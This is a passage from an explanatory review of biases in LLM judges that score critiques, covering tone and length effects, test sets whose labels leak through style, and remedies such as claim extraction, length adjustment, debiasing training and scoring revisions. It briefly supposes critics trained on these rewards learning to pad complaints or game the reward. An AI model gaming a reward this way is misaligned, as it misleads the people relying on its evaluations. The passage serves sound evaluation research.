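Random changes don't explain the better result, because they would affect harmless edits just as much, and those changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict only 8% of the time. Its grades were inconsistent, though. When asked again, it gave the same sentence the same grade only 41% of the time.

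The value for *S* covers only three kinds of harmless edit, namely reordering, formality and formatting. Two other kinds, which changed the length of a sentence, were dropped because the annotators couldn't agree whether they preserved the claim. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether these judges ignore length, and it didn't test hostility. All seven judges were also relatively small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may be more sensitive.

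#### Broader claims and stronger claims

The judges reacted more often when a claim became broader (0.383) than when it became stronger (0.262). The gap is 0.121, with a confidence interval from 0.052 to 0.189. It has the same sign for all seven judges, though it is only 0.003 for Llama 4 Scout. The gap doesn't seem to come from the size of the edits, since the typical change in length was about 5% for both kinds.

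The line between changes of strength and changes of scope is less clear. Deleting "treated early" counts as a change of strength, but it also makes the claim cover people treated late, and judges reacted to such deletions more than to two of the four changes of scope. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that another grouping of the edits fits their results slightly better. The firmer finding is that judges reacted least to edits that removed a hedge or added a word like "markedly", and usually left their verdict unchanged.

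This result and the finding of Macharla Vasu and colleagues that judges lower a paper's score for hedging can both be true. Their hesitant papers had about 12 extra hedges per thousand words, while Chen and colleagues removed a hedge from one sentence. Macharla Vasu and colleagues also asked judges about the quality of a paper, whereas Chen and colleagues asked about unsupported claims. A judge could easily think less of a paper full of hedges and still overlook the removal of a single one.

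Chen and colleagues tested scientific claims, so applying their results to critiques is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because critiques also make claims that can go further than the evidence. A critic who has found one bad table can broaden the claim by writing that "the tables are unreliable", or strengthen a claim by changing "may affect the result" to "invalidates the result". If judges react to critiques as they did to scientific sentences, they will miss many exaggerations of both kinds, and will more often miss the kind that makes a critic sound surer. A harsh rewrite is also most likely to introduce that kind.

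*S* and *R* are useful alongside *T* and *V* because opposite effects can cancel out in an average. A judge that adds two points for harshness on half the plans and subtracts two on the rest has a *T* of 0, but its *S* would probably be low. *R* counts any change of verdict, even one in the wrong direction, so a judge that consistently preferred empty critiques would have a high *R*. Researchers need *V* as well as *R* because *V* would be negative for that judge.

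### Test sets that give the answer away

To score a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with labels that record which critiques are valid. If the valid critiques are also longer, a judge that favors longer critiques will match the labels without checking whether the criticism is correct.

Chen and colleagues looked for leaks of this kind in five public test sets for judges and reward models. They trained three simple predictors to reproduce the labels. One used only the length of a text, another used ten simple measures such as the number of line breaks and the rate of hedges, and the third used short sequences of characters. None was designed to assess the quality of an answer. Four of the sets contain pairs of answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and the best predictor matched between 55% and 67% of the labels. (The fifth set has ratings of single answers and no pairs.)

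The highest figure, 67.4%, was for MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether this is a fault in the test set or whether people prefer longer answers. The padded reviews at NeurIPS make the second explanation plausible. Either way, a judge that agrees with two-thirds of those votes may have done no more than a predictor that uses only style.

RewardBench shows that trying to prevent one shortcut can create another. According to Chen and colleagues, its designers tried to keep the preferred answer from being longer than the rejected one, so that a model couldn't succeed by favouring length. The rule can't have applied everywhere, because the preferred answer is still longer in 40.3% of the published pairs. But choosing the shorter answer is correct in the other 59.7%, so a model that favoured short answers would do better than chance.

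RM-Bench leaked the least of the sets, at 54.7%. It includes every answer in three styles, so each style has both good and bad answers. Writing a harsh and a polite version of both the valid and the empty critique follows the same principle.

A much worse leak occurs when the label depends on how the text was produced. On one such set, from an overlapping group of researchers, the predictors matched 99.6% of the labels. A critique set could easily have the same fault. If researchers ask a model for "a careful, valid critique" with one prompt and "a critique with no valid points" with another, the critiques may differ in vocabulary, length and level of detail. A judge could then tell the two kinds apart without reading the study plan.

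Chen and colleagues propose measuring how much room a test leaves for real skill:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − the best simple predictor's agreement with them

Both agreement scores are corrected for chance. When the difference between them is near zero, even a high score is little evidence about the judge. They also recommend running the predictors on the texts in the form the judge will see, singly or in pairs, because a leak can show up in one form and not the other. Their emphasis on pairs is less well supported, because they compare a chance-corrected score for single answers with plain accuracy for pairs. On the corrected scale, the leak was larger in pairs for two of the four sets and smaller for the other two.

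#### A check for a set of critiques

The same check works for critiques. Before testing any judge, the researchers train simple models to predict which critiques are valid from only their length, punctuation, hedges and short character sequences. All the critiques of one plan should go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise a model may recognize the plan. The researchers then shuffle the labels and repeat the process to see how high a score chance can produce. If the real score is clearly higher, the wording helps predict which critiques are valid.

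Simple predictors won't catch every leak. Comparing patients from different clinics is a common mistake in medical research, so an experienced reader might guess, without seeing the plan, that the complaint about the clinics is valid. A strong language model might make the same guess, so the researchers should also check that one given only the critiques does no better than chance at telling which are valid.

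The researchers can guarantee that result by writing two versions of each plan and pairing every critique with both. In the version used so far, the patients come from different clinics and the plan defines recovery. In the new version, the team assigns the drug at random but forgets to define recovery.

| Complaint | Different clinics, recovery defined | Random assignment, recovery not defined |
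|---|---|---|
| The treated patients come from a clinic with milder cases | Valid | Empty |
| The plan has no definition of recovery | Empty | Valid |

Every critique now appears twice in the same words, once where it is valid and once where it is empty. A predictor given only the critique has to give the same answer both times, so it will be right in exactly half the cases, whatever the critique's length, tone or plausibility. The design also gives a cleaner measure of *V*, because the researchers can compare the same critique's scores when it is true and when it is false. For a judge that never checks the plan, the difference will be zero apart from random variation.

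## Ways to reduce the effect of tone on scores

If a judge's scores depend too much on tone, researchers can change the text it reads, its instructions, the way they process its scores, or the model they use. They can also score the revision a critique leads to instead of the critique's wording. Nobody seems to have tried these remedies on critiques that differ only in tone, so most of the evidence comes from work on length, formatting and confidence in other kinds of text.

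A remedy works if it brings the tone effect *T* closer to zero without also shrinking the validity effect *V*.

### Rewriting critiques in a neutral voice

A model can rewrite every critique in the same flat style before the judge scores it. If the harsh and polite versions of a complaint come out identical, tone can't affect their scores. Using one model for every rewrite also hides whether a person or a machine wrote the original, which matters because some judges favour machine-written text. Soumik recommends something similar for formatting, because most of his judges strongly preferred markdown, but he doesn't report testing it.

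The rewriter may change the criticism as well as the tone. The table shows what could happen to the two harsh critiques of the pneumonia plan.

| Rewrite | Result |
|---|---|
| Valid critique, only the tone removed | The treated patients come from a clinic with milder cases and would recover sooner even without the drug, a flaw serious enough to stop the study. |
| Valid critique, severity erased | The treated patients come from a clinic with milder cases, which may have some effect on recovery times. |
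| Empty critique, only the tone removed | The plan has no definition of recovery and so leaves every doctor free to decide who is well, a flaw serious enough to stop the study. |
| Empty critique, repaired | The plan defines recovery as two days in a row without fever but does not say how often to take patients' temperatures. |

If the rewriter removes a critic's correct assessment of how severe a flaw is, the critic loses credit for it. If the rewriter repairs an empty critique, the critic gets credit for a reasonable point that only the rewriter noticed. Both mistakes make valid and empty critiques harder to tell apart, so they shrink *V* along with *T*.

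A rewriter that isn't given the plan can't repair the critique in this way, because it lacks the plan's definition of recovery. It can still remove the severity, just as GPT-4o exaggerated it when researchers asked for a hostile tone.

Hedges are harder to handle because the critique alone doesn't show whether "may" expresses doubt or courtesy. The safe rule is for the rewriter to leave it in, but the judge can then still penalize the critic for hedging.

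### Grading the points one at a time

A model can extract the critique's points for the judge to grade, instead of rewriting the critique. The extraction rules need to prevent the same mistakes. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a method for training models to compare two answers and write a critique of both. It uses strict rules to measure how well such critiques match human ones. GPT-5.5 extracts the points and is given only the critique.

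The model has to preserve each claim's qualifications, its specificity and whether it is praise or blame. It keeps vague praise, unsupported assertions and every repetition. It must not correct mistakes, supply missing evidence or drop weak claims, and it must quote the words each claim comes from. It leaves out only bare verdicts, formatting and introductions that evaluate nothing. The rules set no target for the number of claims, so the model isn't pushed to pad a thin critique or trim a long one.

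Under these rules, the harsh empty critique of the study plan would yield roughly four claims:

1. The plan is sloppy and amateurish.
2. It has no definition of recovery.
3. Every doctor is therefore free to decide who is well.
4. This is serious enough to stop the study.

Extracting a critique's points into a list doesn't remove tone by itself. A false complaint is still false and just as severe, and an insult stays on the list unless the extractor treats it as a verdict without reasons. But the list confines the insult to one item, where it can less easily affect how the judge reads the others.

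GPT-5.5 then compares every extracted claim with every claim in a human reference critique and scores each pairing from 0 to 1. Vague or contradictory claims get 0. A program pairs the claims one to one so that the total, *M*, is as high as possible. If the critique has *a* claims and the reference has *h*, then:

F1 = 2*M* / (*a* + *h*)

One-to-one pairing stops repeated points from raising the score, which was the problem with Wang and colleagues' reward. In the earlier example, a critique that made one matching point twice and one non-matching point scored 0.57. With one-to-one pairing, the repeat adds to *a* but not to *M*, so the same critique scores 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.40.

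This score, like Wang and colleagues' F1, penalizes true points that the human missed, so the judge also has to check each claim against the target, as in MetaCritique.

For training, Li and colleagues use a different check. One model lists up to five points that a good critique should make, and another labels each as matched (*m* of them), missing (*u*) or incorrect (*e*), which means that the critique contradicts the point. The score is:

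F1 = 2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

This formula doesn't penalize a false complaint about something that isn't on the list. If the list has only the difference between the clinics, a critic who reports it and also falsely claims that the plan doesn't define recovery still scores 1. The extraction formula would give that critic 0.67. In the EnGRICH experiments, the trained model's critiques were about as long as those from other training methods, so there is no sign that it learned to add extra complaints, but longer training might change that.

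### Asking for evidence before the score

A judge that has the plan might not check it, so the instructions should require it to. Before giving any score, the judge could quote the passage that supports or refutes each complaint. For the complaint about the clinics, it would quote the sentences on where the patients come from. The other complaint is that the plan doesn't define recovery. No passage can prove that something is missing, so the judge would look for the closest thing to a definition and find "two days in a row without fever". A program can confirm that each quotation appears in the plan, but not that it is relevant.

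The nearest evidence on such instructions is Soumik's comparison of ways to reduce bias in five judges. The table shows how often each judge chose the better answer on LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially appealing. With the rubric, judges gave five separate scores, including accuracy and clarity. The combined method added step-by-step reasoning to the rubric, ran the comparison in both orders, and counted differing verdicts as a tie.

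| Judge | Plain prompt | Rubric | Reasoning first | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 72% | 76% | 65% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 59% | 71% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 84% | 84% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 82% | 83% | 81% |

Telling the judge to reason before answering was the only method that never clearly hurt, although only Claude improved much. It also weakened the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No method reduced the preference for longer answers in every judge. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones often reason before answering without being told to, so the instruction may help them less.

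The combined method did best on MT-Bench, where it raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58% to 69.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5% to 71%. Both gains remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the paper is inconsistent about whether a third does. The difference between the test sets probably comes from ties. People sometimes call a tie on MT-Bench, but one answer is always better on LLMBar, so a judge that calls a tie there is wrong. Choosing between a valid critique and an empty one is more like LLMBar. The human votes on MT-Bench may also favour longer answers, so the gains there don't necessarily mean the judges became fairer.

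Another instruction is to score tone separately from correctness, as TADDLE's labels do, so that an insult can lower the tone score instead of the correctness score. But people don't keep such scores apart very well. At NeurIPS, padding raised raters' scores for all four qualities they assessed. In the rubric results, using five separate scores made little difference to four of the judges and made Llama worse. It may help to ask about tone in a fresh conversation after the judge has scored correctness, though nobody seems to have compared this with asking for both scores in the same conversation.

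### Strict judges and discerning judges

If a judge's scores seem too high, telling it to be strict may lower them without making it any better at distinguishing good critiques from bad ones.

The invented judge gave harsh empty critiques an average of 7.0 and polite valid ones 6.4. If a strict instruction takes 1.5 points off every score, the harsh empty critiques still score higher, 5.5 to 4.9, and *T* and *V* don't change. But the judge's average across all four kinds of critique falls from 6.3 to 4.8. If human raters also give an average of 4.8, the instruction will appear to have worked perfectly.

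*Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* describes something close to this in real judges. Eight models scored how relevant 3,498 passages were to search queries, from 0 to 3, with prompts that ranged from rude to extremely deferential. The analysis uses two quantities. One is Δ, the judge's average score under a neutral prompt minus the human average. The other is *D*, the change in the judge's average when the prompt's tone changes. Together they show whether the judge has moved towards the human average or away from it:

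*A* = |Δ + *D*| − |Δ|

If a judge scores 0.5 above people and a rude prompt lowers its scores by 0.3, *A* is −0.3 and agreement should improve. If the judge already scored 0.1 below people, the same prompt gives an *A* of +0.3 and agreement should get worse. Across seven of the judges, *A* and the change in agreement correlated at −0.68, even when the two were measured on separate halves of the queries.

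DeepSeek V4 Flash reacted most consistently. Under the neutral prompt, it scored passages 0.54 higher than people did, and both the rudest and the most deferential prompts made it stricter. Each of those prompts raised its agreement with the human scores by about 0.05, from a kappa of 0.43. But the quality of the rankings changed by at most 0.011 for any judge, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some passages changed places, so the prompts did not just shift every score by the same amount. The rude prompts also told the judge to skip explanations, which may account for some of their effect.

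In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested strictness directly. Six small or inexpensive models scored 600 Korean essays and 700 news summaries from 1 to 5. The strict prompt told the judge to assume that the text had flaws, and the lenient one told it to give the benefit of the doubt. In another set-up, a strict and a lenient judge read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds. The researchers then averaged the results. The table also gives the rank correlation with human scores, which measures how closely each set-up's ranking of the texts matched the human ranking.

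| Set-up | Essays, average score | Essays, rank correlation | Summaries, average score | Summaries, rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.49 | | 4.29 | |
| One ordinary judge | 3.35 | 0.50 | 3.94 | 0.46 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 0.50 | 3.67 | 0.45 |
| One lenient judge | 3.57 | 0.48 | 4.23 | 0.42 |
| Strict and lenient judges, after revision | 2.90 | 0.42 | 3.83 | 0.41 |
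| Two neutral judges, after revision | 3.25 | 0.45 | 3.96 | 0.45 |

The strict prompt lowered the average essay score by 0.61 points without significantly changing how the essays ranked. The lenient prompt brought scores closer to human scores but slightly worsened the ranking of the texts.

Having the strict and lenient judges revise their scores didn't make their biases cancel out. The essays' average ended up at 2.90, below the midpoint of 3.15 between the two judges working alone, and the ranking was worse than one ordinary judge's. Song and colleagues conclude that the strict role dominates. They also report that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict one's effect, but they measured both effects from the human average. Compared with the ordinary judge, the lenient prompt raised the summaries' scores by 0.29 and the strict prompt lowered them by 0.26, though the ordinary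 prompt for summaries already called the judge "strict", which complicates that comparison. Their evidence that the strict judge pulls the pair below the midpoint is stronger.

Adding a sceptical judge to argue with a generous one may just lower the scores of critiques overall. Unlike "be strict", an instruction to look up the definition of recovery gives the judge a reason to lower one critique's score and not another's.

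### Adjusting scores for length

Researchers can also keep the judge unchanged and either correct its scores afterwards or control which critiques they compare. They have mostly used these methods to reduce the effect of length.

The simplest control is a cap on length, which stops critics from raising their scores by padding but can also cut content. In the photography study, the models' critiques mentioned fewer topics when the limit was tighter. That may be an improvement if the extra topics were trivial, but a critique of a study plan with six serious flaws needs more room than a critique of a plan with one.

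With matched comparisons, researchers compare only critiques of similar length. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to answers to questions in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*. When they study any bias other than length, they use only pairs in which the worse answer is no more than twice as long as the better one. Matching discards data, and what remains may be unrepresentative. For example, a critic that usually writes at length would be represented only by its shortest critiques.

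Regression adjustment keeps all the data. The researchers estimate how many points the judge adds for each extra word, *β*, and subtract the advantage that a long critique gets. If *s* is the critique's score, *ℓ* its length and *ℓ̄* the average length, the adjusted score is:

*s*′ = *s* − *β*(*ℓ* − *ℓ̄*)

For pairwise verdicts, the corresponding model predicts the probability that critic A beats critic B:

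P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* + *βd*))

Here *d* is how much longer A's critique is and *θ* is A's advantage when the lengths are equal. Setting *d* to zero gives A's length-controlled win rate. If A wins 70% of the time with critiques that are 100 words longer, and *β* is 0.5 per 100 words, the length-controlled rate is 59%. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024 to correct chatbot comparisons for length, and their version has extra terms.

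Regressing scores on length doesn't separate the effect of padding from the effect of content. Suppose the average critique has 200 words, and a judge adds 0.4 points per 100 words for length alone. Longer critiques also tend to make more valid points, which add another 0.6 points per 100 words. A regression on ordinary critiques would give a *β* of 1.0, and the correction would remove both effects. The table shows the result for a 300-word critique that finds two real flaws and a 100-word critique that finds one.

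| | Raw score | Adjusted with *β* = 1.0 | Adjusted with *β* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words, two real flaws | 8.0 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| 100 words, one real flaw | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.9 |

The larger adjustment puts the weaker critique first. To find the right value, 0.4, researchers need copies of critiques that differ only in padding, like the ten reviews at NeurIPS. They would also need to repeat the estimate for each judge, since Soumik's judges ranged from strongly preferring longer answers to possibly preferring slightly shorter ones.

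The same method could adjust for tone, but it would need an automatic measure of tone, and the politeness measure in *RottenReviews* did not correlate with people's judgments of politeness. Adjusting for tone could also penalize accurate critics, because finding real faults can lead to harsher wording, as Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests.

### Choosing or training a different judge

Some judges are much less sensitive to wording than others. Zhou and colleagues tested 18 judges on pairs of answers where people had preferred one to the other. A model rewrote the preferred answer to weaken a superficial feature, such as emotional tone, and rewrote the other answer to add it. Another model checked that the preferred answer was still better, and the researchers dropped the pairs that failed, including 103 of the 500 for emotional tone. The table shows how often a judge's correct choice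 became wrong after the rewriting.

| Judge | Worse answer made more confident | Worse answer made more cheerful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 22.3% |
| Prometheus 7B v2.0 | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Skywork Reward v0.2 (8B) | 21.6% | 14.9% |
| Skywork Reward V2 (8B) | 6.3% | 4.7% |

These figures include some random changes in the judges' choices, so the true effects on the best judges are probably smaller. Across all 12 features tested, 384 of Claude's correct choices became wrong, but 291 of its wrong choices became correct.

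Training a model specifically to judge doesn't guarantee that it will ignore wording. Prometheus, which was trained this way, did worst of all 18 models on confidence. The other three specialized judges also did worse than every general-purpose model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, though they are small and mostly old. Better data seems to help. The two Skywork models in the table are the same size and from the same family, and Zhou and colleagues credit the newer one's robustness to a larger and cleaner set of human preferences.

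Researchers have also trained judges directly against bias. They create worse answers that have an attractive superficial feature, then teach the judge to prefer the better answer. For judges that write out a verdict, they use reinforcement learning. For judges that output only a number, they use contrastive learning, which pushes the scores of good and bad answers apart. They report that this training reduces the biases while largely preserving the judges' general ability.

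The method always gives the feature to the worse answer, so a judge could learn that confident answers are bad rather than that confidence doesn't matter. The test of wording might not reveal this, because it also gives the confident wording to the worse answer, and a judge that penalized confidence would do very well. For critiques, the training pairs should include a valid harsh critique beating an empty polite one as often as a valid polite critique beats an empty harsh one, so that neither favoring nor penalizing harshness helps the judge.

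EnGRICH trains the judge by rewarding its reasons as well as its choice, which should make it harder to succeed by reacting to tone. With Gemma 3 12B as the judge, 17% of the correct choices came with a flawed critique, as assessed by GPT-5.5. Without the reward for reasons, the share was 26%. Li and colleagues did not test whether the trained judge was less sensitive to tone.

### Why a panel repeats its members' mistakes

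Combining several judges reduces their independent errors, but not an error they share. Suppose judge *j* gives a critique the score *q* + *b* + *eⱼ*, where *q* is the score it deserves, *b* is a bias that every judge has, and *eⱼ* is that judge's own random error. The average score from many judges will be close to *q* + *b*, so the shared bias remains. All six judges in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues favoured confident papers over hesitant ones, so a panel of those six would too.

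Yang and colleagues measured how much model judges' votes depend on one another. They used the error correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the votes are always right or wrong together. When they asked the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, *ρ* was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models.

To predict a panel's accuracy, they assume that the chance of a correct vote varies from question to question and follows a beta distribution, a standard way to describe an uncertain probability. Its parameters are *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the accuracy of a single vote and *s* = 1/*ρ* − 1. If a judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 84% of the time. With a *ρ* of 0.7, the formula gives only 71%. The formula's predictions were typically within one percentage point of the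 real panels' accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine points.

Panels of judges from different companies also did worse than independent votes would. The judges shared a prompt, and they may share biases from similar training data. A mixed panel can cancel opposite biases, such as when one judge favors long critiques and another favors short ones, but researchers have to measure the biases first to know whether it will.

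Letting judges debate may add little to the accuracy of the strongest judge alone. When Yang and colleagues paired Qwen3 4B with GLM-5.1, the pair's accuracy on LLMBar was 0.897, compared with 0.900 for GLM-5.1 alone. Even the apparent benefit to the weaker judge is uncertain, because the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened.

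### Scoring the revision instead of the critique

Authors mostly want criticism that helps them improve their work. A judge could therefore ignore how a critique is written and score what happens when somebody acts on it. For the study plan, one model would revise the plan using the critique, and a second copy of that model would revise it without one. If *Q* is the quality of a plan, the critique's score would be:

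gain = *Q*(revision with the critique) − *Q*(revision without it)

The reviser would respond to the polite, valid critique by assigning the drug at random, which would remove the seeded flaw. It might respond to the harsh, empty one by adding a second definition of recovery, which would leave the flaw in place and perhaps contradict the first definition. Researchers can check directly whether a seeded flaw is gone, so they don't need a judge's overall impression.

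Li and colleagues tested EnGRICH's critiques partly in this way. For each question, a model wrote eight answers. The critic chose two and wrote a critique, and the first model, told to change only what the critique called for, then edited the answers into one. On mathematics, programming and open-ended questions, the EnGRICH critic led to larger improvements over the model's direct answers than critics from three other training methods did.

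That result doesn't isolate the effect of the critiques, because each critic chose its own two answers. Picking a good answer out of eight would improve the result even if the critique were worthless. A cleaner test would give every critic the same two answers. The mathematics and programming results were checked objectively, for example by whether the code passed its tests. But GPT-5.5 judged the revised answers to the open-ended questions, so a preference for style could again affect those scores.

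The score also depends on the reviser. A valid critique might get no credit because a strong reviser noticed the difference between the clinics without it, while a weak reviser might understand the problem but fail to fix it. Some flaws can't be fixed. If the team had already run the study, no rewriting could make the two groups comparable, but an editor deciding whether to publish would still need to know about the problem.

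A critic trained on this reward could learn to write the corrected passage without explaining the correction. The revised plan would be better, but the team might make the same mistake next time. An instruction to "assign the drug at random" is also less useful than the reason for it to an editor deciding whether the objection is sound.

Tone can still affect the result if the reviser reacts to it, for example by making bigger changes after an insult or ignoring a suggestion that sounds tentative. Researchers can measure this by giving the reviser the harsh and polite versions of each critique and comparing how often the seeded flaw disappears.
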